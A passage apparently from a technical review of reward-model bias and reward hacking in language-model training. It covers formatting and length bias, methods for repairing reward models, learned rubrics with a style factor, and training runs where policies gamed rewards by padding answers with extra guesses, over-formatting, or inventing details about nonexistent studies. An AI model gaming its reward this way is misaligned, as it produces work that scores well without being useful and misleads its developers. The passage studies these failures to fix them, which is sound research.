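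In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses after each round and the reward model scores them. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a single round of DPO, using the same 60,000 prompts and a starting model that used less formatting. After the first 20,000 prompts, the iterative version used about as much formatting as the single-round version did after all 60,000, and its use of formatting kept increasing. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores new responses throughout training, also ended with more formatting than single-round DPO. Iterative DPO and PPO seem to exploit a reward model's bias more fully because each new set of responses it scores is already more formatted than the last.

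### Repairing the reward model

The simplest fix is to delete every training pair that contains the format, but this removed 57% of Zhang and colleagues' data. The resulting model had almost no bias for or against bold text and lists, but its accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They got better results by splitting the score into a quality part and a format part, and penalizing any correlation between the quality part and the number of bold words or list items. That model had about as little format bias, and its accuracy was 72.8%.

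In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) keep the data and add to it. They first ask a language model which qualities should determine the score, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites existing answers to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The rewrite can also change the answer's form, because a clearer answer may be longer. The researchers therefore attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer helps with the new question, so the reward model should learn that the remaining differences don't matter.

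This approach doesn't require a list of surface features, which is useful when developers don't know what a policy will exploit. Srivastava and colleagues report gains of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. But RewardBench doesn't hold content fixed while varying style, so much of the gain could come from judging content better.

RM-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote both answers in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. In Easy pairs the right answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that judged only correctness would do about equally well on all three, except where the short versions lose content.

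In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) repair a reward model without retraining it. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and recorded the reward model's internal activity on both. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which features of this activity responded strongly and consistently to Markdown. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. SteerRM sets the top ten Markdown features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response. This raised accuracy on Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

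Most of the format features were in the first few layers, where models tend to process symbols and local patterns. This may explain why removing them did little harm to judgments of content. The method requires an existing sparse autoencoder for the model family. It also targets Markdown, so it could leave a preference for long answers in place.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, present CIRM, a method that looks for neurons whose activity rises or falls with five measurable features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the question. It then fixes those neurons at their median values, so that they contribute the same amount to every response. The intervention changes less than 2% of neurons, and less than 0.1% in FsfairX. This may be why FsfairX's accuracy on Hard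 pairs hardly changed, going from 49.8% to 49.0%.

The remaining repair keeps the same preference pairs but changes how much weight each one gets. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on 74,508 pairs and then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. If the versions that fit a given training pair better also did better on Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. They calculated weights intended to make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Normal and Hard ones, and retrained it from scratch. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

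Accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. The same weights raised it by 16.0 points in a smaller model from the same family and 13.6 in a larger one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. The researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the test, so these figures overstate the method's benefit. On RewardBench 2, which they had used only to choose settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Estimating the effect of each pair took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, whereas SteerRM needs no training.

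### When a repair goes too far

Removing a reward model's preference for elaborate answers should lower its accuracy on Easy pairs somewhat, because it got many of them right only by favoring the more elaborate answer. The correction has gone too far when accuracy on Hard pairs exceeds accuracy on Easy pairs, since the model then scores plainer answers higher regardless of their content.

*Patterning in Practice* includes a baseline in which the researchers weighted training pairs by length alone, on a similar scale to their own weights. With this baseline, Hard accuracy ended up above Easy accuracy, and the loss on RewardBench 2 was much larger than with their full method.

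Shinoda and colleagues report figures for another length-only repair, which uses a set of responses to estimate the score that length alone predicts, then subtracts it. The table compares this repair with CIRM and with *Patterning in Practice*, which also tried setting separate targets for five kinds of prompt.

| Reward model | Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
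| | CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| | Subtracting the effect of length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| | Subtracting the effect of length | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| | Reweighting, three goals | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| | Reweighting, fifteen goals | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

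Subtracting the effect of length raised FsfairX's Hard accuracy by 30 points and cut its Easy accuracy by 29. After the correction, the model favoured plain answers about half as strongly as it had favoured elaborate ones. The average stayed at 71.3%, so it revealed neither the original bias nor its reversal. In GRM, the same correction brought all three scores to between 67% and 70%, close to what a model unaffected by style would get. Whether a length correction overshoots therefore depends on the reward model.

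CIRM avoids this problem, which Shinoda and colleagues consider an advantage. But it leaves nearly all of the gap between Easy and Hard pairs. The gap shrank from 41.0 to 38.6 points in GRM and grew slightly in FsfairX.

After reweighting with three goals, accuracy was still higher on Easy pairs than on Hard pairs overall, but not for every kind of prompt. The largest reversal was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to help rather than refuse. For these questions, accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, little better than chance, while accuracy on Hard pairs rose from 74.9% to 89.1%.

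The researchers traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. These pairs favor longer answers, but they also teach the model not to refuse harmless requests. The method removed some of that useful training when it cut the pairs' average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels on 27% of them. When the researchers restored the weights to 1, the drop on Easy pairs shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on Hard pairs remained.

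### Fixed texts and changing policies

These tests all score existing texts, but a policy in training writes new ones and learns from their scores. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) removed formatting from responses at several points in a training run and measured how much this reduced unearned reward, which is the training reward minus the gold reward. At step 100, formatting accounted for −20% of the increase in unearned reward since the start, because it still raised the gold reward more than the training reward. By step 600, it accounted for 35%. When they picked the best of up to 256 responses from the starting model, formatting accounted for none of the increase. A deletion test on the starting model's responses would have missed this problem, which appeared only after hundreds of training steps.

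Formatting was also only part of what the policies learned to exploit. Eight editing rules, covering closing summaries, disclaimers and repeated sentences as well as formatting, explained between 6% and 30% of the increase. Some policies learned to invent details about studies and places that don't exist, which a program can't simply delete as it can a heading. In the training runs that accompanied the deletion tests, the measured effects of deletions on reward explained only about half of how the policies' writing changed, mainly because they leave out length.

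A better score on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy. Shinoda and colleagues used several reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model, which was the most accurate on both benchmarks, often produced weaker policies than much smaller models with some correction for bias. Length correction had mixed effects. When FsfairX chose the pairs for a Gemma model, subtracting the effect of length made the trained policy's answers 21% shorter. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 58.6% to 51.3%, but rose from 55.3% to 60.6% when the comparison adjusted for length. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so the 51.3% may partly reflect its bias toward long answers.

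## A published design that multiplies a rubric score by a style factor

A developer who finds that a judge favours certain surface forms can give it a better rubric for training and measure surface form separately, with ordinary code. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory and three universities about agents that do AI research. In one part of the work, they trained a model to write better for human readers. An LLM judge scored the text against a rubric, and in one experiment the researchers multiplied that score by a style factor, which measures how closely the text's surface form matches that of a human original.

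### Judges that prefer model prose

The main task was to write a missing section of a computer science paper. The model received the rest of the paper and a target length matching the original section, which served as the expert reference.

Li and colleagues first checked whether existing judges could recognize the expert's work. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol as both writers and judges. When asked which of two sections was better, the judges preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so position doesn't explain the result. They then scored the sections with rubrics that a language model had written for each paper, and the model-written section scored higher every time.

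The rubrics were part of the problem. The standard prompt called for criteria that named the paper's own claims, methods and results, so a section could score well by summarizing the whole paper. The expert's section lost points for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere. Correcting for Markdown or length would not fix this, because the fault is in what content the criteria reward.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in *LitReview Arena* and compared it with human judgments. They asked 105 researchers to compare anonymous drafts of literature reviews in their own fields. Models won 208 of the 904 decisive comparisons with human drafts, or 23%. In chess-style ratings based on the experts' choices, human drafts scored 1,669 and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 1,449. Ratings based on an LLM judge's choices reversed that order, with human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2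 at 2,490.

On overall usefulness, that judge agreed with the experts 60.6% of the time but with a second LLM judge from another company 74.7% of the time. A developer who checked one judge against the other could mistake a shared bias for accuracy. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found the same preference in summaries, and it was stronger when the model's summary shared less wording with the human one.

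Human text is not always better, though. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert readers preferred human excerpts to those of a prompted model 82.7% of the time, but they preferred the model's excerpts after it was fine-tuned on an author's books. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people found human and model stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while an LLM judge gave every model story a perfect score on several measures. Li and colleagues assume the expert's section is better, but their human comparisons don't test this because they compare a trained model with an untrained one.

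### Learning a rubric from expert text

To correct the rubrics, Li and colleagues revise the instructions for writing them, which they call a meta-prompt. The procedure has five steps.

1. A language model follows the meta-prompt to write a rubric of four to six weighted criteria for the missing section.
2. A judge scores the human section and a model's section from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and a program takes the weighted average.
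3. The program subtracts the model's score from the human's to get the human–model gap.
4. Another language model, the optimizer, reads the average gap and the judge's brief reasons for each pair of scores, starting with the worst cases. It then rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap.
5. The researchers repeat the cycle and keep the best meta-prompt.

They tested this on 52 sections from 13 papers, giving the optimizer results for 32 sections and using the other 20 for validation. A length limit on the meta-prompt forced the optimizer to merge criteria instead of adding new ones.

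On the validation sections, the average human score minus the average model score rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76 at the fifth of seven iterations. The human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the model average fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three quarters of that change came from lower model scores. The averages of 5.0 and 2.7 differ by only 2.3, so they probably come from a later iteration than the peak. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, wrote the model sections and judged both sets. The human sections still led by 1.65 points when GPT-5.6 was the judge.

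The best meta-prompt gives up to 40% of the weight to staying within the section's scope. One minor detail from elsewhere in the paper limits the score on that criterion to 5 out of 10. Abstracts lose points for giving exact numerical results in addition to broad gains, although many readers would want the main number there.

That rule shows a risk in the method. The optimizer looks for criteria that separate human text from model text, and a criterion can do that without measuring quality. Li and colleagues told it to find "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and checked the rubrics on papers of different quality. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones. A rubric that merely detected human authorship should have given similar gaps for all three. This check is limited because Muse Spark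 1.1, rather than a human editor, rated the papers' writing.

Zhao and colleagues used the experts' actual votes instead of assuming that human text is better. They gave their judge similar past comparisons, including the experts' choices, and research gaps taken from human drafts. Its rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792. This method requires new expert judgments, whereas Li and colleagues can use any collection of good published writing.

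A better rubric doesn't make up for a weak judge. Even with learned rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B scored model-written text above human-written text by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia sections. Stronger judges favoured the human text on both.

### Training and the worst of three rubrics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B as a writer, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round, they learned a second set of rubrics aimed at the trained model's remaining faults, and trained on both sets. They kept a third set for testing.

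For the final scores, they changed the judge to GPT-5.6 and rescaled each rubric so that the human section scored 10. They ranked writers by the lowest of their three scores, so a model couldn't reach the top by satisfying only one rubric. The table includes the model after one round of training.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
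| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

After one round, the model scored higher than the human experts on the rubrics it was trained on. But its score on the second set dropped by 3.4 points, and its score on the third didn't change. Some drop on the second set was likely, because that set was designed to expose this model's faults. The unchanged third score is stronger evidence, and it suggests that much of the apparent improvement was specific to the training rubrics.

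The second round did raise the third score, from 8.4 to 9.6. This is the best evidence of improvement in the table, because the model never trained on those rubrics. The third score is also the fairest comparison with other writers, and the model ties with Claude Opus 5.5 on it. The model leads the overall ranking because of its scores on the first rubrics, which it had trained on and Opus had not.

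Changing the judge guards against a different problem, a policy that has learned one judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-scores responses with three leading models and gives credit only when all three agree. Since all three use the same rubric, this can't show what the rubric leaves out. *Checking the Checkers* describes medical training runs where this mattered. Even when a strong judge was used in training, judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

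*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore evaluates without a rubric, using two judges from different model families. For prose, however, judging without a rubric would bring back the preference for model-written text that the learned rubrics were meant to correct.

In the story task, the model read about 2,500 words of a novel and wrote the next 300 or so. The novels used to learn and test the rubrics were by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. One round of training raised the model's score from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than any other model tested. But Li and colleagues used the same learned rubrics for training and testing and changed only the judge. Given how one round of training affected the paper-writing model, the gain might have been smaller under a second set of rubrics.

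On Wikipedia sections, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The researchers suspect the training judge was too weak for this task.

### Blind comparisons by the researchers

Li and colleagues also compared sections by the trained and untrained models for papers they had written themselves, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model 16 times and the untrained one twice. For stories, they preferred the trained model 19 to 1.

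Results this lopsided would be very unlikely if readers had no preference, even with so few comparisons. The readers knew their own papers well, so they were good judges of whether a section fit. But they also knew what the training was meant to change and could have recognized the trained model's work from its narrower focus, which is a bigger concern than the number of comparisons. Independent readers would give stronger evidence, and the researchers describe both comparisons as small and preliminary.

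These results concern training with learned rubrics in general. They don't show whether adding the style factor helped.

### How the style factor works

Li and colleagues added the factor because their LLM judges were unreliable on properties that a program can measure exactly. The factor is the average of scores for 12 features:

$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} \times \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12} s_f$$

Three features describe layout and sentences: the number of paragraphs, the average sentence length and its standard deviation. Four describe vocabulary: average word length, the share of words with at least seven letters, the share of distinct words, and the share of words that occur only once. Another four count commas, semicolons, dashes, and question and exclamation marks per 100 words. The last is the share of the text that is dialogue.

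For each feature, the program finds the distance between the model's value *x* and the value *h* in the human original, and divides it by the standard deviation σ across human texts:

$$z_f = \frac{|x_f - h_f|}{\sigma_f}$$

With *b* as the lowest possible score, or floor, the feature's score is

$$s_f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_f \le 1 \\[1ex] 1 - (1-b)\,\dfrac{z_f - 1}{3} & \text{if } 1 < z_f \le 4 \\[2ex] b & \text{if } z_f > 4 \end{cases}$$

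Suppose the original averages 17 words per sentence, the standard deviation across human texts is 4 words, and the floor is 0. A continuation that averages either 7 or 27 words per sentence is 2.5 standard deviations away, so its score for this feature is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5. If the other 11 features score 1, the factor is 11.5/12, or about 0.958, and a rubric score of 8 becomes a reward of 7.67.

With a floor of 0, a single feature can lower the reward by at most one twelfth, or 8.3%. A policy would still gain from overusing semicolons if that raised its rubric score from 8 to 8.8, because 8.8 × 0.917 is 8.07. Beyond four standard deviations, small corrections to a feature don't raise the reward. A higher floor weakens the penalty, and at 0.5 the 27-word sentences would reduce the reward by only 2.1%. Li and colleagues don't give the floor they used.

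Better style can make up for a lower rubric score because the reward multiplies the two, whereas it could not if style were a condition for receiving the reward. Raising the style factor from 0.61 to 0.71 increases the reward by 16%, the same as raising the rubric score by 16%.

The rubric scoring already includes a separate length multiplier. It gives full credit between 88% and 115% of the target length and falls to zero over a further 20% on either side. In early tests without a length instruction, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores. The limit led strong models to spend much of their reasoning counting words.

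### What changed in training

Li and colleagues compared training with and without the factor, in what they call a small study. The rubric scores match those for the story task. The table shows eight of the 12 features and the two overall scores.

| Measure | Human | Untrained | Rubric only | Rubric and factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Average sentence length | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
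| Standard deviation of sentence length | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Share of distinct words | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Share of words used once | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Style factor | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
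| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric alone doubled the average sentence length and increased the use of semicolons almost tenfold. The untrained model had been below the human average on both measures, and this training raised it above the average on both. Training with the style factor left both measures much closer to the human average and produced text with more paragraphs. The factor did not measurably lower the rubric score, which stayed at 8.2.

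Other features hardly improved. Dashes and question marks remained far rarer than in the novels, and vocabulary became slightly less varied than with the rubric alone. The factor may have failed to restore variety because the average drop was small, and the factor doesn't penalize differences of less than one standard deviation.

The overall factor rose from 0.61 to 0.71, only a little above the untrained model's 0.68. The table gives one figure for each model and doesn't show how much it would vary between training runs. The improvements in sentence length and semicolon use are large, but the small changes in vocabulary could be due to chance.

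### What matching human statistics leaves out

The factor's main strength is that it penalizes deviations in both directions. It discourages the 27-word average, which a bonus for longer sentences would have encouraged. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) shows a similar overshoot in a model that rewrites AI text in a more human style. Contractions in its output rose to more than twice the human rate, and on five of 11 measures the output overshot the human average by at least as much as the original AI text had fallen short of it. A measure that counted only movement in the right direction would have scored this as success.

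But the 12 features are a poor measure of whether a passage is any good. Shuffling the sentences within each paragraph would make a story incoherent but leave every feature, and therefore the style factor, unchanged. Only the rubric score could fall.

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such measurements predict readers' opinions. Three professional copy-editors marked faults in news articles and short answers and said whether each text was "slop", low-quality text of the kind people associate with AI. Problems with relevance, information density and tone predicted these verdicts best. The best set of automatic measures, based on sentence structure, would rank a random "slop" text above a random acceptable one only 64% to 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The editors often disagreed about the verdict, which limits how well any measure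 could predict it.

The factor also compares each passage with a single original that the model never sees. The next 300 words of a novel might be a conversation or a description of a house, so a good continuation could differ from the author's in dialogue, punctuation and paragraphing. The human score of 1.00 in the table is automatic because the factor is comparing the original with itself. If each feature follows a normal distribution and the floor is 0, passages drawn at random from the same population of human passages would average about 0.87.

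A model that always wrote with the average human value of every feature would score higher, about 0.94. So the factor rewards typical passages more than human variety, although Li and colleagues want the model to resemble the human distribution. A developer who wants variety would have to compare a batch of outputs with a batch of human texts.

*Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that word-level statistics like these become less reliable in long texts, where style depends on voice, rhythm and how the discourse develops, and that changes of topic easily distort them. It instead trains a separate model to judge stylistic similarity. That model might recognize voice better, but it would replace a transparent calculation with another learned score that a policy could exploit.

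The two trained story models have the same rubric score but different surface form, so asking readers in a blind comparison which continuations they prefer would test the factor directly. Li and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it is unknown whether the shorter sentences and extra paragraphs made the stories better to read.

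## Reports of surface gaming from training runs

Developers also discover surface gaming by accident, when the reward looks good but they read the outputs or run a separate test and find the model doing something nobody wanted. Reports of such runs show that these failures occur, but not how often, because developers seldom publish runs in which nothing odd happened and several of the reports present the researchers' own fix.

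Some of these rewards give credit for good form even when the task has failed, others give credit for extra attempts at matching the reference answer, and others penalize one fault in a way that pushes the model into the opposite one.

### Paid for form without success

Verma (2026) describes the simplest case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, the book that reported the GDPO attempts discussed earlier. A developer trains a model on problems it can't yet solve and adds a small reward for showing work and boxing the answer. The format score rises to 1 while accuracy stays at 0. According to Verma, this pattern causes the most common complaint in online threads about such training, usually from someone who thinks it is a bug. Verma proposes rewarding format only when the answer is right. The chapter gives no figures from a run, so it is weaker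 evidence than the other cases. The outcome is also not inevitable, since the 0.5B model described earlier improved on both measures when its reward combined format and accuracy.

Verma's own search agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, failed in a more complicated way. Its reward added four terms to the word-overlap F1 of the answer:

$$r = F_1 + w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_d\,d - w_a\,a$$

Here *g* is grounding, which compares the words of the answer with those of the retrieved passages. The penalties *c*, *d* and *a* are for the number of tool calls, similar queries and malformed calls, respectively. The program computed all four by parsing the transcript, without judging whether the answer was right. A wrong answer copied from a retrieved page could therefore score well on grounding. Because the reward was a sum, good form also raised the reward for failed attempts.

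| Step | Training score | Exact match, held-out questions | What else Verma saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses ran into the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit already doubled |

Only the held-out test revealed the problem. Verma first suspected the length limit and doubled it, but the collapse came back, and Verma concluded that the additive reward was the cause.

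The evidence for that diagnosis is mixed. Another chapter attributes the same fall in exact match to the F1 term. F1 alone can cause such a fall because it gives partial credit to answers that exact match rejects. The size of the fall is also uncertain if it comes from the project's early evaluations, which used about 36 questions per dataset. Verma calculates that a score near 50% on so few questions has a margin of error of about ±16 points.

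The repair multiplies the four extra terms by a gate that opens as F1 rises:

$$r = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,\left(w_g\,g - w_c\,c - w_d\,d - w_a\,a\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma says a wrong answer now gets no reward for good behavior, but this is true only if the answer shares no words with the gold answer. "Mexico City" has an F1 of 0.40 against "New York City", which gives a gate of 0.24, a third of its maximum. The gate also removes the penalties when F1 is 0, so an attempt that fails completely is not penalized for any redundant or malformed calls, even if those calls caused the failure.

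Verma tested the gate by training a version without it. That agent did worse than the gated one and its performance declined, but it didn't collapse, so the additive reward can't fully explain the earlier collapse. The book describes this comparison without giving scores. The result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' controlled tests, in which conditioning a surface term usually improved accuracy.

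### A score of zero on easy problems

In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a case they call "format hacking", but it may reflect the grader more than the models. RLAR is a system in which a language-model agent chooses or writes a reward function for each prompt. They compared it with other rewards on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and chat. The instructions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, asked for the final answer after "####", and those for MATH, a set of competition problems, asked for it in a box. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The alternatives to RLAR include three reward models, SkyLlama, SkyQwen and SeedX.

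| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH | Average, nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 32.0% | 19.8% | 29.1 |
| SkyLlama | 0.0% | 35.8% | 29.3 |
| SkyQwen | 0.0% | 67.0% | 33.5 |
| SeedX | 0.0% | 72.6% | 35.1 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 92.0% | 56.2% | 45.9 |
| Hand-written rules | 95.3% | 53.8% | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 93.7% | 59.8% | 47.2 |

The model trained with SeedX had the best MATH score in the table, 72.6%, but scored zero on the 1,319 GSM8K problems. A model that solves most competition problems should solve at least some grade-school ones. Feng and colleagues read the outputs and found that the three models had put every answer in a box, including those for GSM8K. The grader probably searched for "####" and found no answer to compare.

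The untrained model's 32.0% may also be partly due to the grading program misreading its answers. Verma describes a Qwen3 model that looked broken on GSM8K because a 512-token limit cut off its reasoning and the grading program then took an intermediate number as the answer. With a longer limit and a stricter grading program, the untrained version of that model scored 89.5%.

Omitting the "####" marker is a failure to follow an instruction, and software that reads answers after it would fail on these outputs, but it is not a loss of mathematical ability. The results also don't show that the reward models scored boxed answers higher. They may have scored both formats equally, in which case the policies drifted into using boxes because nothing discouraged it. Scoring the same answers with each marker would show which explanation is right.

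The zeros also have a large effect on the comparison. RLAR leads SeedX by an average of 12.0 points, 10.4 of which come from GSM8K. Feng and colleagues could find out how much of this lead is real by regrading the saved responses with a program that accepts either marker, much as Lyu did with boxed and unboxed answers.

To correct this, RLAR writes grading programs suited to each kind of problem, and the model trained this way used the right marker on both sets. But rules do not always help. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, their hand-written rules lowered its GSM8K score from 60.5% to 42.4%, while RLAR raised it to 73.6%.

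Feng and colleagues also report that training with GPT-5 as the judge made outputs 30% longer than training that relied partly on rules. Their table shows a larger difference. With Qwen3, the GPT-5-trained model wrote 48% more than the RLAR model, and with Llama it wrote 43% more. Both GPT-5-trained models wrote over twice as much as the models trained on hand-written rules. Feng and colleagues conclude that reward models based on language models have a latent bias toward long answers, but six of the eight models they trained with other learned scores wrote less than they had before training. The GPT-5-trained models scored highest on the chat test, but GPT-5 also graded that test, so it can't show whether the extra text was useful.

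### Paid for more attempts at a match

A reward that compares an answer with a reference can also fail if it doesn't penalize extra guesses. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended medical questions. One reward gave full marks if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the answer box, and the trained model often put several answers there.

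The researchers noticed this when they read the responses, and it also showed in their evaluation, where they had told an LLM judge to mark such answers down. By that measure, accuracy fell from 43.2% before training to 25.2% after. A copy of the model trained on multiple-choice questions scored 46.3% on the same test, so the drop probably reflects hedging more than lost medical knowledge.

They also trained models to give ranked lists, since doctors often consider several possible diagnoses. One reward gave 1 point if any item on the list matched the reference. A second gave 1/*k* if the first match was in position *k*, to encourage models to put the right answer near the top. Adding items to the end of a list can't lower either reward, and can raise both if nothing has matched yet.

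GRPO's normalization can keep the second reward from discouraging long lists. A match in position 100 earns only 0.01, but if no other list in the group contains a match, that 0.01 gives the same advantage as a reward of 1.

The average list grew from 2.4 items before training to 5.9 with the first reward and 17.0 with the second. Four other starting models, including Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, ended up averaging over 700 items. The reward is only part of the explanation, because the untrained 7B model already averaged 186 items when prompted to reason first, and a version trained to imitate multiple-choice answers averaged 142. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that models start repeating themselves near the end of a list and become less likely to stop. The 17-item lists were varied, which fits better with a model trying different guesses than with repetition.

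Lists were shorter in two cases. When an LLM judge decided whether an item matched, the 7B model averaged 4.5 items and ranked correct answers higher. AlphaMed, a medical model that had already had reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, also did not develop the huge lists. With a simpler judging prompt, however, the model learned to write vague or grouped answers that earned more reward, while its ranking score fell from 48.7 to 26.2. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also propose a version of the reward that penalizes length.

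*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behavior in a model that names the emotions of a person in a video. The model can answer in any words, so the accuracy score uses emotion wheels, charts that group related emotions, to treat "joyful" and "happy" as the same answer. This is sensible in an evaluation because the choice of synonym shouldn't affect the score. When the score is used as a reward, though, the model can add near-synonyms without losing points, and each extra word is another chance to match. The paper reports long, redundant lists of emotions in the trained model's output.

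When the reward consisted only of F1, Verma's search agent issued many near-identical queries without becoming more accurate. Extra searches occasionally helped and rarely hurt, so the reward did not discourage them. The penalties for tool calls and for similar queries were meant to prevent this, but Verma had not finished the runs that removed each penalty separately, so it is unclear which of them matters.

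### Pushed to the opposite extreme

A length penalty can discourage excess guesses, but it can be too severe. Lian and colleagues tried three penalties. Each multiplies the accuracy score by a factor that equals 1 until the model names more emotions than the reference does, and then falls. In the formulas, *m* is the number of emotion words in the reference and *n* is the number in the answer.

| Penalty | Factor when *n* > *m* | 3 in reference, 6 in answer | 1 in reference, 2 in answer | Score, average of three runs |
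|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 1/(*n* − *m* + 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 67.74 |
| Proportional | *m*/*n* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 68.05 |
| Logarithmic | log *m* / log *n* | 0.61 | 0 | 68.00 |

All three penalties ended the overlong answers. Without a penalty, the model scored 68.39 in a single run, so the penalties lowered accuracy by less than a point. Lian and colleagues prefer the last two because the inverse penalty, which they describe as the strictest, led to what they call "reward degradation". But the logarithmic penalty is not always the mildest. If the reference has only one emotion, log *m* is 0, and a two-word answer loses its entire accuracy reward even if one of the words is right.

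The penalties also didn't remove the habit completely. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the model's scores on sentiment analysis, where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model naming finer shades of emotion than the task needed.

Verma's search agent may have overshot in a similar way. With F1 alone, it searched far too much. With penalties on tool calls and similar queries, it made only about one query per question by step 1,000, and its exact match had already fallen by then. (Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, which doesn't fit that figure.) Some of the test questions need two or three searches. A later version learned to make 2.5 queries per question on MuSiQue, a set of such questions, and its score on a small validation set rose from 0% to 6.7%. The penalties plausibly discouraged searches the agent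 needed, but Verma didn't test this separately.

A model can also become too brief even when the reward doesn't penalize length. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text. Their reward combined rule-based answer checks where possible, a reward model for open-ended questions and a format term. Responses grew steadily shorter than the starting model's, and some were incomplete. The rules gave a lucky guess the same credit as a full solution, which may have encouraged short answers, although accuracy rose at the same time.

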